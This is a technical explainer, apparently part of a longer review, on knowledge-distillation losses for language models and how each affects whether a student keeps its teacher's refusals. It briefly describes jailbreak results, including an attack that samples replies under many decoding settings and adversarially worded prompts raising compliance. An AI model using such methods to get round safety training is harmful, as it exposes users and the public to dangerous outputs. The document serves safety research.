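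This is correct, but training changes a token's probability through its logit, and a rare token's probability barely changes with its logit. The two effects cancel, so forward KL's gradient on a logit, qᵢ − pᵢ, is never larger than one. Mixing is therefore not needed to prevent an explosion at the logits. Its effect there is to weaken the upward pull on tokens the student rarely produces. Forward KL pulls a token's logit up with strength pᵢ, and skew forward KL multiplies this by (1 − α)qᵢ/mᵢ, the student's share of the blend. With α = 0.1, the pull falls by half when the student's probability is a ninth of the teacher's, and by more than 99% when it is a thousandth.

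Reverse KL has an unbounded gradient at the logits, because log(qᵢ/pᵢ) grows without bound as the teacher's probability pᵢ approaches zero. Skew reverse KL caps that logarithm at log(1/α).

### One disagreement under six losses

Suppose only two tokens can start a reply, "I" (leading to a refusal) and "Sure". The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.001 and 0.999. The student would then almost never give the refusal that the teacher usually gives.

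| Loss | Value | Largest possible value | Gradient on the logit of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 5.89 | none | −0.899 |
| Reverse KL | 2.29 | none | −0.0091 |
| Skew forward KL (α = 0.1) | 1.84 | 2.30 | −0.0088 |
| Skew reverse KL (α = 0.1) | 1.65 | 2.30 | −0.0078 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.52 | 0.69 | −0.0034 |
| Total variation | 0.90 | 1 | −0.0010 |

The values in the second column are a poor guide to how strong the gradients are. Total variation is larger than Jensen–Shannon here, but its gradient is less than a third as strong. Forward KL is only about three times skew forward KL, but its gradient is about 100 times as strong. The divergences also have different scales, so 0.90 is close to the maximum for total variation but moderate for plain forward or reverse KL.

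In this example, skew forward KL behaves like reverse KL. If plain gradient descent adjusts only these two logits, raising "I" from 0.1% to 50% takes about 14 times as many steps with skew forward KL as with forward KL. The difference shrinks quickly as the student improves. Once "I" reaches 10%, the gradient is −0.40 with skew forward KL and −0.80 with forward KL.

Real training differs from this in two ways. First, common optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients, so multiplying a loss by ten changes very little. The size of the gradient at one position relative to others is what matters, and every loss except forward KL gives a small gradient where the student is confidently wrong. Second, the student uses the same weights in every context, so it may recover a refusal in one context by learning from another.

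### Jensen–Shannon and total variation for whole replies

The forward and reverse KL divergences between two models' distributions over replies each split exactly into one term per token. The total variation between those distributions is at most the sum of the average differences at each token, and it can be much smaller. Jensen–Shannon doesn't split exactly either, because the midpoint of two distributions over replies is not the product of the midpoints at each token.

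f-DISTILL, a 2023 framework by Wen, Li and colleagues, applies f-divergences to whole sequences. According to *KDFP* (Swift and Psounis, 2026), its modular design lets researchers compare forward KL, reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon and total variation within one method. The last two are symmetric and suit a developer who wants neither a student that covers everything nor one that settles on a single kind of reply. Ko and colleagues used only KL-based losses because total variation does not split into per-token terms, but they suggest that adding it late in training might help.

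Others use a weighted form of Jensen–Shannon:

β KL(p‖m) + (1 − β) KL(q‖m), with m = βp + (1 − β)q

*Explain in Your Own Words* (Kim and Baek, 2026) states that the gradient of the generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence approaches that of forward KL as β goes to zero and that of reverse KL as β goes to one. This holds only after rescaling, because the loss itself vanishes at both ends. Ko and colleagues point out that a developer can't make both mixtures mild, because the first term is a skew forward KL with α = β and the second is a skew reverse KL with α = 1 − β. Their experiments used β = 0.9, so the first term compared the teacher with a blend that was already 90% teacher.

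Swift and Psounis tried several weights and chose β = 0.25. They describe this as a blend of 75% teacher and 25% student, but their formula gives the reverse. They distilled a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model into a 1.4-billion-parameter one. The student averaged 0.436 over nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 0.423 after ordinary distillation with forward KL and 0.424 with no further training. Their method also matches the teacher's internal activations, so it's hard to tell how much the divergence contributed.

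Kim and Baek apply weighted Jensen–Shannon mostly to tokens where the student is uncertain and the teacher is confident. They want to correct a reasoning student only where it needs help and otherwise let it use its own words. This weighting would further reduce the correction for the student that opens with "Sure" 99.9% of the time, because that student is very certain.

### DistiLLM and DistiLLM-2

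DistiLLM combines a skew loss with a more efficient way of using text generated by the student. Generating this text took up to 80% of training time in earlier methods. DistiLLM starts by training mostly on a fixed dataset, uses more student text when the loss on held-out data rises, and stores that text for reuse.

Ko and colleagues first tested the losses alone, distilling the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 into the smallest GPT-2 on a fixed dataset. Across five sets of instructions, ROUGE-L averaged 18.9 with forward KL, 19.3 with reverse KL, 20.8 with weighted Jensen–Shannon, 21.6 with skew forward KL and 21.7 with skew reverse KL. Both skew losses worked best with an α of 0.1, and at higher values performance fell much more with skew reverse KL than with skew forward KL. Adding the scheme for student-generated text raised the skew reverse KL average to 22.9. The complete method took 1.6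 times as long to train as plain distillation, while competing methods took three to seven times as long.

The gains fit DistiLLM's aim of keeping the teacher's main behaviour without forcing a small student to match every option it can hardly represent. They fit the instability argument less well, because forward KL's logit gradient is already bounded. Skew losses may help largely because they put little weight on tokens the student is unlikely to learn.

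*DistiLLM-2* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses skew forward KL on replies written by the teacher and skew reverse KL on replies written by the student. The first raises the student's probability for what the teacher tends to write, and the second lowers its probability for its own replies that are unlikely under the teacher. This resembles direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to raise the probability of a preferred reply relative to a rejected one. An earlier attempt to distil with the DPO formula itself failed because it lowered the probability of the student's own replies so far that the student lost much of what it had learned in pre-training and wrote degenerate text.

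They trained three small models on 50,000 prompts and asked language-model judges to compare the models' replies with those of a fixed older model. The table shows the average share of comparisons each model won.

| | Qwen2-1.5B | Danube2-1.8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 30.3% | 27.0% | 28.6% |
| Forward KL on a fixed dataset | 41.2% | 40.0% | 49.5% |
| DistiLLM | 56.4% | 52.4% | 70.3% |
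| DistiLLM-2 | 58.7% | 56.5% | 74.8% |
| Teacher | 76.1% | 83.0% | 90.2% |

DistiLLM had already achieved most of the improvement over forward KL. In a breakdown on one test set, applying one loss to teacher text and the other to student text raised DistiLLM's average from 41.6% to 43.6%, and two adjustments during training raised it to 46.5%. One adjustment steadily increases the weight of skew reverse KL. The other keeps training stable by giving a larger α to samples on which teacher and student disagree strongly. If a student has almost lost a refusal, a larger α would weaken the correction further.

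Ko and colleagues found that the student did worse when they replaced the teacher's replies with those of a stronger model, Llama-3-8B. They conclude that a reply's likelihood under the teacher may matter more than its quality. Skew losses are still used. *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation* (2026), for example, adopts both skew losses because they are more stable when the teacher and student are continuing different texts.

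### Adjustable and diversity-aware losses

ABKD, a 2025 method by Wang, Yang and colleagues, replaces the choice between forward and reverse KL with two adjustable exponents, conventionally α and β. With a and b in their place, to avoid confusion with the skew, the α-β-divergence is

D(p‖q) = −(1/ab) Σᵢ [pᵢᵃ qᵢᵇ − (a/(a+b)) pᵢᵃ⁺ᵇ − (b/(a+b)) qᵢᵃ⁺ᵇ]

ABKD's divergence becomes forward KL when a = 1 and b approaches zero, and reverse KL when b = 1 and a approaches zero. It is strictly an f-divergence only when a + b = 1. The upward pull on a token's logit is pᵢᵃqᵢᵇ/a, so b controls how much the student's low probability weakens the correction. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, the gradient on "I" in the two-token example is −0.031, over three times reverse KL's but only about a thirtieth of forward KL's. ABKD is designed to let a developer choose how many of the teacher's less common behaviours to keep.

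*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* starts from a different fault in reverse KL, overconfidence. Let token m be the target, the next token in the training text. Reverse KL then splits into two parts:

KL(q‖p) = KL(q̃‖p̃) + (1 − qₘ) KL(q̂‖p̂)

The first part compares how much probability the two models give to the target and to all other tokens combined. The second compares how they divide the remaining probability among those other tokens. A student can shrink the second part by learning the right division or by raising qₘ so that little is left to divide.

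For example, suppose the teacher gives three tokens 80%, 15% and 5%, the student gives them 80%, 5% and 15%, and the first token is the target. The student already matches the teacher on the target, so the first part contributes no gradient to the target's logit. The second part contributes −0.8 × 0.2 × 0.55, or about −0.09, so training pushes the target's probability above 80%, whereas forward KL would give that logit no gradient.

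Diversity-aware reverse KL replaces the factor 1 − qₘ with a constant, usually 0.5 or 1. Raising the target's probability then no longer reduces the penalty for errors among the alternatives, so the student has to learn their relative probabilities. The loss is designed to keep reverse KL's focus on likely tokens while preserving the teacher's second- and third-ranked tokens.

In the experiments, the average confidence of a student's predictions was 0.75 with forward KL and 0.91 with reverse KL, higher than the teacher's. Distinct-2, the share of word pairs in the output that are not repeats, fell from 0.755 with forward KL to 0.601 with reverse KL. The new loss raised it to 0.622, recovering about a seventh of the difference. Some of the variety under forward KL may be incoherence, though, since those students had lower ROUGE-L scores.

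### How far the rankings hold up

The same paper reran the competing losses with identical data, teachers and training settings. The averages below are ROUGE-L scores on five sets of instructions, with the earlier DistiLLM results for comparison. DistiLLM's Jensen–Shannon result uses β = 0.9.

| Loss | DistiLLM, small GPT-2 | Rerun, small GPT-2 | Rerun, medium GPT-2 | Rerun, OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
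| Forward KL | 18.9 | 16.7 | 19.6 | 20.9 |
| Reverse KL | 19.3 | 19.3 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 20.8 | 18.6 | 20.7 | 21.4 |
| Skew forward KL | 21.6 | 19.4 | 19.6 | 20.9 |
| Skew reverse KL | 21.7 | 19.5 | 20.4 | 20.6 |
| α-β-divergence | – | 19.7 | 21.1 | 21.7 |
| Diversity-aware reverse KL | – | 20.8 | 21.5 | 23.1 |

Skewing forward KL raised the smallest student's score by 2.7 points in both DistiLLM and the rerun. In the rerun, that gain nearly disappeared with the medium GPT-2 and was zero with OPT. Skewing reverse KL helped by 2.4 points in DistiLLM, but in the rerun it made almost no difference to the small GPT-2 and slightly hurt the other two students. The rerun left out DistiLLM's training on a general text corpus and any fine-tuning of the student before distillation. Such differences in training seem to matter about as much as the skew.

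The rerun also tested an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL. It scored between the two plain losses for all three students, whereas in Wu's experiments it had mostly beaten both. One possible problem is that equal weights may not give the two losses equal influence. In a toy example, reverse KL's gradient was more than three times as large as forward KL's early in training, and at times eight times as large.

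Diversity-aware reverse KL has the highest average for every student, but the method comes from the same paper as these results, and all the losses were tested at only one set of training settings. Luong and Chen found that raising the temperature could reverse the order of forward and reverse KL, so small differences in this table do not justify a firm ranking.

### Task scores and refusals

The main experiments for DistiLLM, DistiLLM-2 and diversity-aware reverse KL measure overlap with reference answers, judges' preferences, or success at tasks such as translation, mathematics and programming. They do not measure refusals or toxic or biased replies, so they do not test how these losses affect safety.

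Task scores cannot replace such tests, because a student that has lost every refusal can do as well on harmless instructions as one that has kept them all. Among the students that Budathoki's group distilled, higher utility was associated with a higher attack success rate (ASR).

Ko and colleagues suggest in *DistiLLM-2* that distilling a model before preference training "can significantly contribute to building safe AI". Their evidence is that a Gemma student distilled with DistiLLM-2 before DPO won 76.3% of comparisons, while one given ordinary fine-tuning before DPO won 46.1%. But the judge compared replies to general instructions, and its preferences there are weak evidence of whether the student would refuse a dangerous request.

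If a student has nearly stopped refusing, every loss here except forward KL gives only a weak gradient back towards the teacher, which is some reason for concern. The gradients are closer together for a student that still refuses fairly often, so the formulas predict much less about that case. If the training text never reaches a point where the teacher would refuse, no loss can correct the student's refusals directly. To test these predictions, one could distil copies of one student with each loss on the same mix of harmful and harmless prompts, track the probability of a refusing opening during training, and measure ASR and over-refusal rate at the end.

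## Training on the teacher's text or on the student's own

Every divergence compares teacher and student at particular points in a text, so a developer has to choose the text as well as the divergence. In off-policy distillation, the text comes from the teacher or a fixed dataset, while in on-policy distillation the student generates it during training. Both terms come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a model's way of choosing its next action (here, the next token).

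### Four combinations

It is easy to read "on-policy" as "reverse KL", because many recent methods use both and because reverse KL between whole replies is an average over text from the student. But a developer who defines the loss token by token can combine either divergence with either kind of text:

- Forward KL on text from the teacher or a dataset is ordinary logit distillation, as in the pretraining experiments by Busbridge's group.
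- Reverse KL on the same kind of text is what Wu's group and Luong and Chen tested with GPT-2.
- Forward KL on the student's text is the basic on-policy loss in Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*.
- Reverse KL on the student's text is the loss in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 report from an American AI company, and, with some changes, in MiniLLM.

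Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD), a method from Agarwal's group, has separate settings for the divergence and the source of the training text. The source setting, λ, is the share of the text that the student writes, from 0 (all from a dataset) to 1 (all from the student). An earlier method, ImitKD, also mixed the two sources but had not been tested on student text alone.

Forward KL can also be used on text the student wrote. The student's reply supplies only the prefixes, and after each one the loss compares the two models' full next-token distributions, weighting tokens by the teacher's probabilities. It therefore pulls the student strongly towards the teacher's "I" even if the student's reply opened with "Sure". The source of the text affects this loss only from the second token of the reply on, because the prefix for the first token is just the prompt.

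Developers still have to choose a divergence when the text is fixed. To save memory, they often compare the teacher's and student's probabilities for only a few tokens at each position. Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl* explains that forward KL then needs the teacher's most likely tokens, while reverse KL needs the student's, so the two give different results on the same completion.

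### Exposure bias

A student trained off-policy learns to continue text from a good writer, but in use it has to continue its own. Suppose that at 1% of positions it picks a token its teacher would never write. About 13% of 200-token replies (0.99²⁰⁰) would then contain no such token. In the other 87%, the student has to continue from text unlike what it trained on, which may lead to further mistakes. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias.

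Agarwal and colleagues took their remedy from imitation learning, which trains robots and other learners to copy an expert. The learner acts, the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the learner trains on those labels. Researchers disagree about how much exposure bias harms language models. Agarwal and colleagues cite one paper arguing that it may not be critical and several that link it to poor text.

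### One on-policy step

Thinking Machines Lab's version of a training step has four parts.

1. The student writes a reply to a prompt, and the program records the probability q that the student gave to each token.
2. The teacher processes the prompt and reply in a single pass, which yields the probability p it would have given to each of those tokens after the same prefix. The teacher writes nothing itself.
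3. Each token gets a reward of log p − log q, which is positive if the token is more likely under the teacher than under the student.
4. An update to the student's weights makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely.

Averaged over the student's choices, the reward is exactly minus the reverse KL at that position. But each reply samples only one token there, which matters for rare behaviour. For the student that opens with "Sure" 99.9% of the time and a teacher that opens with "I" 90% of the time, "Sure" gets a reward of −2.30 and "I" gets 6.80. About three quarters of the total upward push on "I" comes from the one reply in a thousand that opens with it. A short run may contain no such reply, leaving only the weak push from penalising "Sure".

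In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a small Qwen3 model got a question about ice cubes in a frying pan wrong because it treated the problem as arithmetic and overlooked that ice melts. The larger teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the reasoning before it.

The same could happen with a refusal. The teacher's text gives the student examples of how a refusal begins and continues, but none of what to write after the student itself has begun with "Sure, here is how". When the student trains on its own text, it reaches that point, and the teacher's probabilities can steer it back if the teacher tends to break off there and decline. But a teacher that almost always refuses at the first token rarely writes such a beginning, and it might not refuse after one. If it would carry on instead,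 its probabilities will favour the harmful continuation.

### What GKD found

Agarwal's group distilled a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters into students with 77 to 800 million. All the students had first been fine-tuned with supervision, because the teacher can only give useful feedback on text of reasonable quality. Averaged over student sizes, the gain from on-policy training was 2.1 times as large as the gain from standard distillation on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic. In summarisation, a student trained on its own summaries of 5% of the articles, with no human-written summaries, beat one trained by standard distillation on the full dataset.

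The best divergence depended on the task. On general instructions, reverse KL did much better than forward KL. On translation, versions of Jensen–Shannon divergence beat both. On summarisation, the choice made little difference under greedy decoding, but at temperature 1 the more mode-seeking losses gave better and less varied summaries. Comparisons of losses, like refusal rates, can therefore depend on the decoding method.

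A later experiment allows a rough comparison of the two choices. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics. The table shows average accuracy on four tests.

| Divergence | Text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (plus cross-entropy) | Teacher's | 28.8% |
| Forward KL | Half teacher's, half student's | 27.6% |
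| Forward KL | Student's | 30.0% |
| Reverse KL | Student's | 30.4% |

Switching from forward to reverse KL on student text gained 0.4 points, and switching from teacher to student text under forward KL gained 1.1, although the first row also used different training software and an additional loss. An equal mixture of the two texts did worse than either alone, so the benefit doesn't rise steadily with the share of student text. These gaps are all small. The source of the text seems to matter at least as much as KL direction for accuracy, whereas direction mattered more for entropy in Zucchet and Linderman's experiments.

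### MiniLLM and the value of looking ahead

GKD treats the student's reply as fixed once it exists. The update improves each next-token distribution but ignores the fact that choosing a different token would have led to different prefixes later. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, include this effect. They minimise reverse KL over whole replies with policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method, in which each token is credited with the rewards for itself and for everything after it:

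Rₜ = log(pₜ/qₜ) + log(pₜ₊₁/qₜ₊₁) + … up to the end of the reply

Here pₜ and qₜ are the probabilities of the token the student wrote. This rule penalises "Sure" for a harmful answer that follows it if the teacher gives that answer a low probability. Under GKD or the Thinking Machines recipe, any penalty on "Sure" depends only on that token.

Looking ahead makes training less stable, so Gu and colleagues made three corrections. The sum Rₜ is noisy, so they calculate the current token's part exactly, over the whole vocabulary, and sample only the later part. Rewards are negative on average, so longer replies get lower totals and the student drifts towards short or even empty ones. They divide the total by the number of remaining tokens to remove this bias. Small students also learned to repeat phrases, because the teacher scores repetition highly. To counter this, Gu and colleagues draw each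 token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student.

Because of that mixture, MiniLLM's training text comes partly from the teacher. With the teacher and student from the "Sure" example, about 18% of training replies would open with "I", compared with 0.1% if the student generated them alone. Gu and colleagues reweight each token to offset the mixing, which cancels most of the effect on the opening. But to reduce noise they use only the current token's weight, so the student is still trained substantially on continuing a refusal.

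Most later methods leave out the look-ahead and score each token only by its own reward. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this gives a biased estimate of the gradient for whole replies but a lower worst-case bound on its variance. The bound grows with the square of the reply's length, compared with the fourth power when future rewards are counted. Thinking Machines Lab tried counting future rewards and saw no improvement.

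### Costs and scores at Thinking Machines Lab

Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on a larger reasoning model's replies to 400,000 prompts. The student then solved 60% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. The company extrapolated from the fine-tuning trend to estimate that reaching 70% with teacher text alone would have taken about 2 million prompts.

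On that estimate, on-policy distillation needed a ninth of the computation if the teacher's replies already exist, and a thirtieth if someone has to generate them. These ratios exclude the first 400,000 prompts and depend on an extrapolation. The company used an 8-billion-parameter teacher because it worked slightly better, but calculated the computation for a 32-billion-parameter one, which if anything understates the reduction.

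The report also quotes a comparison by the Qwen team, which readers could mistake for the company's own result. From a similar starting point, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% on AIME 2024 in 17,920 GPU hours, and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

In a second experiment, the company trained Qwen3-8B on its internal documents, and the model's score on IF-eval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 85% to 45%. With 30% chat data mixed in, the score fell only to 79%. The company then trained the mixed-data model by on-policy distillation, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, on chat prompts unrelated to the documents. Its IF-eval score recovered to 83%, and its score for knowledge of the documents rose from 36% to 41%. A developer could try to restore lost refusals the same way, but the experiment did not measure refusals.

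Fine-tuning a model on text it wrote earlier does not have the same effect as on-policy distillation. When the company fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the model's own replies, instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. The company attributes this to each batch differing slightly from the model's true distribution, so the model drifts from its starting point while the training text stays the same. On-policy distillation keeps generating new text from the student and trains it towards a fixed teacher.

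### Where on-policy distillation goes wrong

Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always corresponds to behaviour that is likely under the teacher. This holds for each next token given its prefix, but it doesn't guarantee that the whole reply is good. Fu and colleagues show a student stuck in a repetition loop while the teacher's probabilities for the repeated tokens remain high. After several repetitions, another one is a reasonable prediction. The central question of *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) is how reliable guidance remains as the student changes.

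The teacher's guidance becomes less reliable as the student's reply gets longer. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, cut off long student solutions at various points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 0.37 higher than the student's after 1,000 tokens, but only 0.02 higher after 16,000. In training, replies of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens worked best. With a limit of 15,000, the student's predictions became erratic first at the end of its replies, then earlier and earlier. Most refusals are far shorter, so this should matter less for them than for refusals that follow long reasoning.

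Some failures come from scoring only the sampled token at each step. Fu's group found that most sampled tokens get negative rewards, so the few with positive rewards, often fillers, have a lot of influence. Differences in tokenisation make this worse. The teacher and student may split the marker that opens a reasoning passage at different points, so the student is penalised for writing the right text. Excluding such markers from the loss raised a student's average on five mathematics tests from 36.4 to 40.7.

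Their main remedy compares the two models over the teacher's most likely tokens at each prefix, and it scored 41.7 without excluding any markers. Tokens outside the teacher's list get no direct gradient, which could matter for safety. If "Sure" is not on the list, the loss does not directly make the student less likely to say it.

Reverse KL on student text also reduces variety. Jin's group found that positions where the model was very uncertain (entropy of at least 1) made up 18.5% of the teacher's tokens but only 6.8% of the distilled student's. Their method adds forward KL wherever the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8, and it raised the average accuracy in the table above to 31.7%. A teacher that opens with "I" 84% of the time, "Sure" 11% and "Here" 4% has an entropy of about 0.5, so the method would use plain reverse KL there. When the teacher is this confident, the student would not get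 the forward KL that could restore a refusal it has nearly lost.

A stronger teacher can also be a worse choice. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the teacher with the highest performance was the least effective for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student. A teacher's effectiveness depended on whether its token scores separated the student's right answers from its wrong ones. Li and colleagues took a small model that reinforcement learning had improved at mathematics and distilled it on-policy from its own earlier version. It lost almost all of the improvement. The student fell to about the same level when the teacher was a larger relative of that earlier version, even though this teacher scored slightly higher than the student had before distillation. If refusals behave the same way, a carefully trained student could lose them when distilled from a more capable teacher that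 lacks that training.

The training loss may not reveal such damage. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained students only on mathematics problems that the students were failing. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations, even as the KL kept falling. The same procedure raised accuracy by 4.6 points when failures did not dominate the training problems. A developer who tries to repair refusals by training only on harmful prompts that the student answers could have the same problem. These results are about mathematics, but they are a reason to track the attack success rate directly and not rely on the KL.

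### Starting with the teacher's text

Li's group got one failing combination to work by fine-tuning the student on 200,000 of the teacher's replies before on-policy training. This student stayed ahead of one trained on-policy from the beginning. The second student didn't get the same amount of extra training, so some of the gain may come from more data. But the fine-tuned student also agreed with the teacher on likely tokens much more often from the start of on-policy training, which was the purpose of the fine-tuning.

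Thinking Machines Lab recommends the same order because fine-tuning on teacher text can introduce tokens the student would hardly ever write, and training with reverse KL can then select among them. If a student refuses, opening with "I", in one of every thousand replies to harmful prompts, a batch of 256 replies would probably contain no refusals to reward. If fine-tuning on the teacher's refusals first raised that rate to one in ten, a batch of the same size would contain about 26 refusals.

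## The argument that reverse KL preserves refusals

Several recent safety methods use reverse KL because it is mode seeking. In *PolicyAlign*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) train a student model to match a teacher, which is a copy of the same model with a written safety policy in its prompt. They argue that, for safety, the student needs to stop giving probability to replies that break the policy, but doesn't need to cover every plausible reply from the teacher. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) argue that reverse KL is better at driving a model towards one explicit way of refusing.

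For a large teacher and a small student, the argument goes like this:

1. On a harmful prompt, the teacher's distribution has a large refusal peak and a small compliance peak.
2. The student is too small to represent both.
3. Reverse KL makes the student concentrate on one peak, and it picks the larger one.
4. Forward KL would spread the student over both peaks, so the student refuses more firmly with reverse KL.

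The argument also assumes that the training prompts include some the teacher refuses. The good results in the two papers do not confirm the argument, because the papers mainly compare their methods with other training methods, such as supervised fine-tuning and DPO, not with the same methods under forward KL.

### Whether the teacher has two peaks

The large refusal peak is realistic for plain harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 330 harmful instructions from HEx-PHI. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma model opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. There seems to be a small compliance peak as well. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never gave harmful answers under normal decoding settings, but an attack that samples replies under many different settings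 succeeded on 54.9% of the same instructions.

Compliance may be the larger peak for disguised requests. Wu, Fang and colleagues found that the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fulfilled 0.58% of the plain requests in AdvBench but 62.26% of the adversarially worded ones in WildJailbreak. These are shares of prompts, not probabilities for a single prompt, but a model that fulfils most disguised requests is probably more likely to comply than refuse on many of them. If such a model were the teacher, a student that copied only its larger peak would comply with those requests even more often than the teacher.

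The two-peak picture hardly applies to the teacher in *SafeSteer*. Li, An and colleagues create this teacher by adding a refusal direction to the student's internal activations at every token. The direction separates harmful from harmless prompts and influences whether the model refuses. The teacher refuses harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, so it has almost no compliance peak for a mode-seeking student to leave out.

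The loss also differs from reverse KL because it sums over only 50 tokens associated with refusing. Each term, q log(q/p), is lowest when q = p/e, so the loss as written favours a student that gives these tokens about 37% of the teacher's probability. The method works, but its results are weak evidence about reverse KL.

### What a small student cannot represent

Even a tiny student can represent both peaks on a single prompt, because a softmax can have more than one. Its limited capacity becomes a problem when it has to treat many prompts differently. In the default version of Zucchet and Linderman's toy model, 2,048 contexts share 128 adjustable weights for each token, so the student cannot fit every context separately.

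The equivalent for refusals is a student that cannot tell two prompts apart. Suppose the teacher refuses them with probabilities a₁ and a₂, and the student must give both the same refusal probability, r. The total forward KL is lowest when the differences r − a₁ and r − a₂ cancel, so r is the arithmetic mean:

r = (a₁ + a₂) / 2

For reverse KL, the derivative with respect to r is the difference between the student's log-odds of refusing, log(r/(1 − r)), and the teacher's. These differences must cancel too, so the student's odds are the geometric mean of the teacher's:

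r/(1 − r) = √[a₁/(1 − a₁) × a₂/(1 − a₂)]

For example, if the teacher refuses 99% of the time in one case and 30% in another, its odds of refusing are 99 to 1 and about 0.43 to 1. The geometric mean of these odds is about 6.5 to 1, which is a refusal rate of 86.7%.

| Teacher refuses first prompt | Teacher refuses second prompt | Student, forward KL | Student, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 30% | 64.5% | 86.7% |
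| 70% | 1% | 35.5% | 13.3% |
| 99% | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 49.5% | 9.0% |

Reverse KL gives more weight to the teacher's more confident verdict. In the first row, this makes the student refuse more than under forward KL, as the argument predicts. In the second row, the teacher has low confidence on one prompt and is almost certain to answer the other, so reverse KL makes the student refuse less. In the last row, lowering the teacher's probability of refusing a harmless prompt from 1% to 0.01% hardly changes the forward KL student but cuts the reverse KL student's refusals from 50% to 9.0%.

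When the teacher is nearly certain to refuse one prompt and equally certain to answer the other, a student trained with reverse KL refuses half the time rather than selecting either peak. This fits Zucchet and Linderman's expectation that reverse KL will raise entropy in some contexts even when it lowers entropy on average.

Reverse KL can also make a student refuse more often without making its refusals more accurate. If the second prompt in the first row is a harmless question that sounds alarming, the student trained with reverse KL refuses it 86.7% of the time, nearly three times as often as the teacher.

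These examples are illustrations, not estimates for real models. A real student can tell most harmful requests from most harmless ones, so the averaging should matter mainly for requests that are hard to classify.

### Where the student starts

The two losses can also behave differently when the student is able to match its teacher, because training stops before it does. The table gives the negative gradient on the refusal logit, so a positive number means the student is pushed towards refusal. The only options are refusing and complying, so a push towards one is an equal push away from the other.

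| Student refuses | Teacher refuses | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.50 | 1.73 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.014 |
| 99% | 30% | −0.69 | −0.05 |

The first row is the earlier two-token example, in which forward KL pushes the student towards refusing about 100 times as hard.

In the second row, the student gives a harmful token 50% probability, while the teacher gives it 0.1%. Reverse KL pushes that token down more than three times as hard as forward KL does. It still pushes harder as the student improves. When the token's probability has fallen to 5%, the push is 0.19 with reverse KL and 0.05 with forward KL.

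Reverse KL thus does little to add a missing refusal. It strongly suppresses a harmful continuation, but only if the student already gives a reasonable probability to something else. If the harmful token has 99.9% of the student's probability, as in the third row, reverse KL hardly lowers that probability.

A low average loss does not rule this problem out. Forward and reverse KL have nearly the same gradient when the student is close to the teacher, but Zucchet and Linderman point out that the ratio of their probabilities must be close to 1 for every token. This is a much stronger condition than a small average KL.

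*PolicyAlign* may select the prompts where this matters most. For each candidate prompt, Wu, Fang and colleagues compare the probabilities the student assigns to its own reply and to the teacher's, then keep the prompts with the largest difference. The student has the most to learn from these prompts, but it may also be least likely to refuse them, in which case reverse KL pushes it least towards refusing. The students were instruction-tuned models that already refused most plain harmful requests, so few prompts may have been as extreme as those in the table.

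Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, note that their method activates an ability to refuse that the model already has, so it may help less if earlier training has overwritten that ability.

### The mix of training prompts

The shared-prompt calculation also shows how much the student's refusal rate depends on the mix of training prompts. Suppose the student cannot tell harmful prompts from a group of harmless ones, and the teacher refuses 99% of the time on the harmful prompts and 1% of the time on the harmless ones. Under forward KL, the student's refusal rate is the weighted arithmetic mean of these two rates, where the weights are each group's share of the training prompts. Under reverse KL, the student's odds of refusing are the geometric mean of the teacher's odds on the two groups, with the same weights.

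| Harmful share of the prompts | Student refuses, forward KL | Student refuses, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 89.2% | 97.5% |

Raising the share of harmful examples in the training data from 1% to 90% increases the refusal rate by 87 percentage points under forward KL and 96 under reverse KL. For any given share, the refusal rates under the two losses differ by at most 17 points. Reverse KL amplifies the majority, which is harmless in ordinary instruction data.

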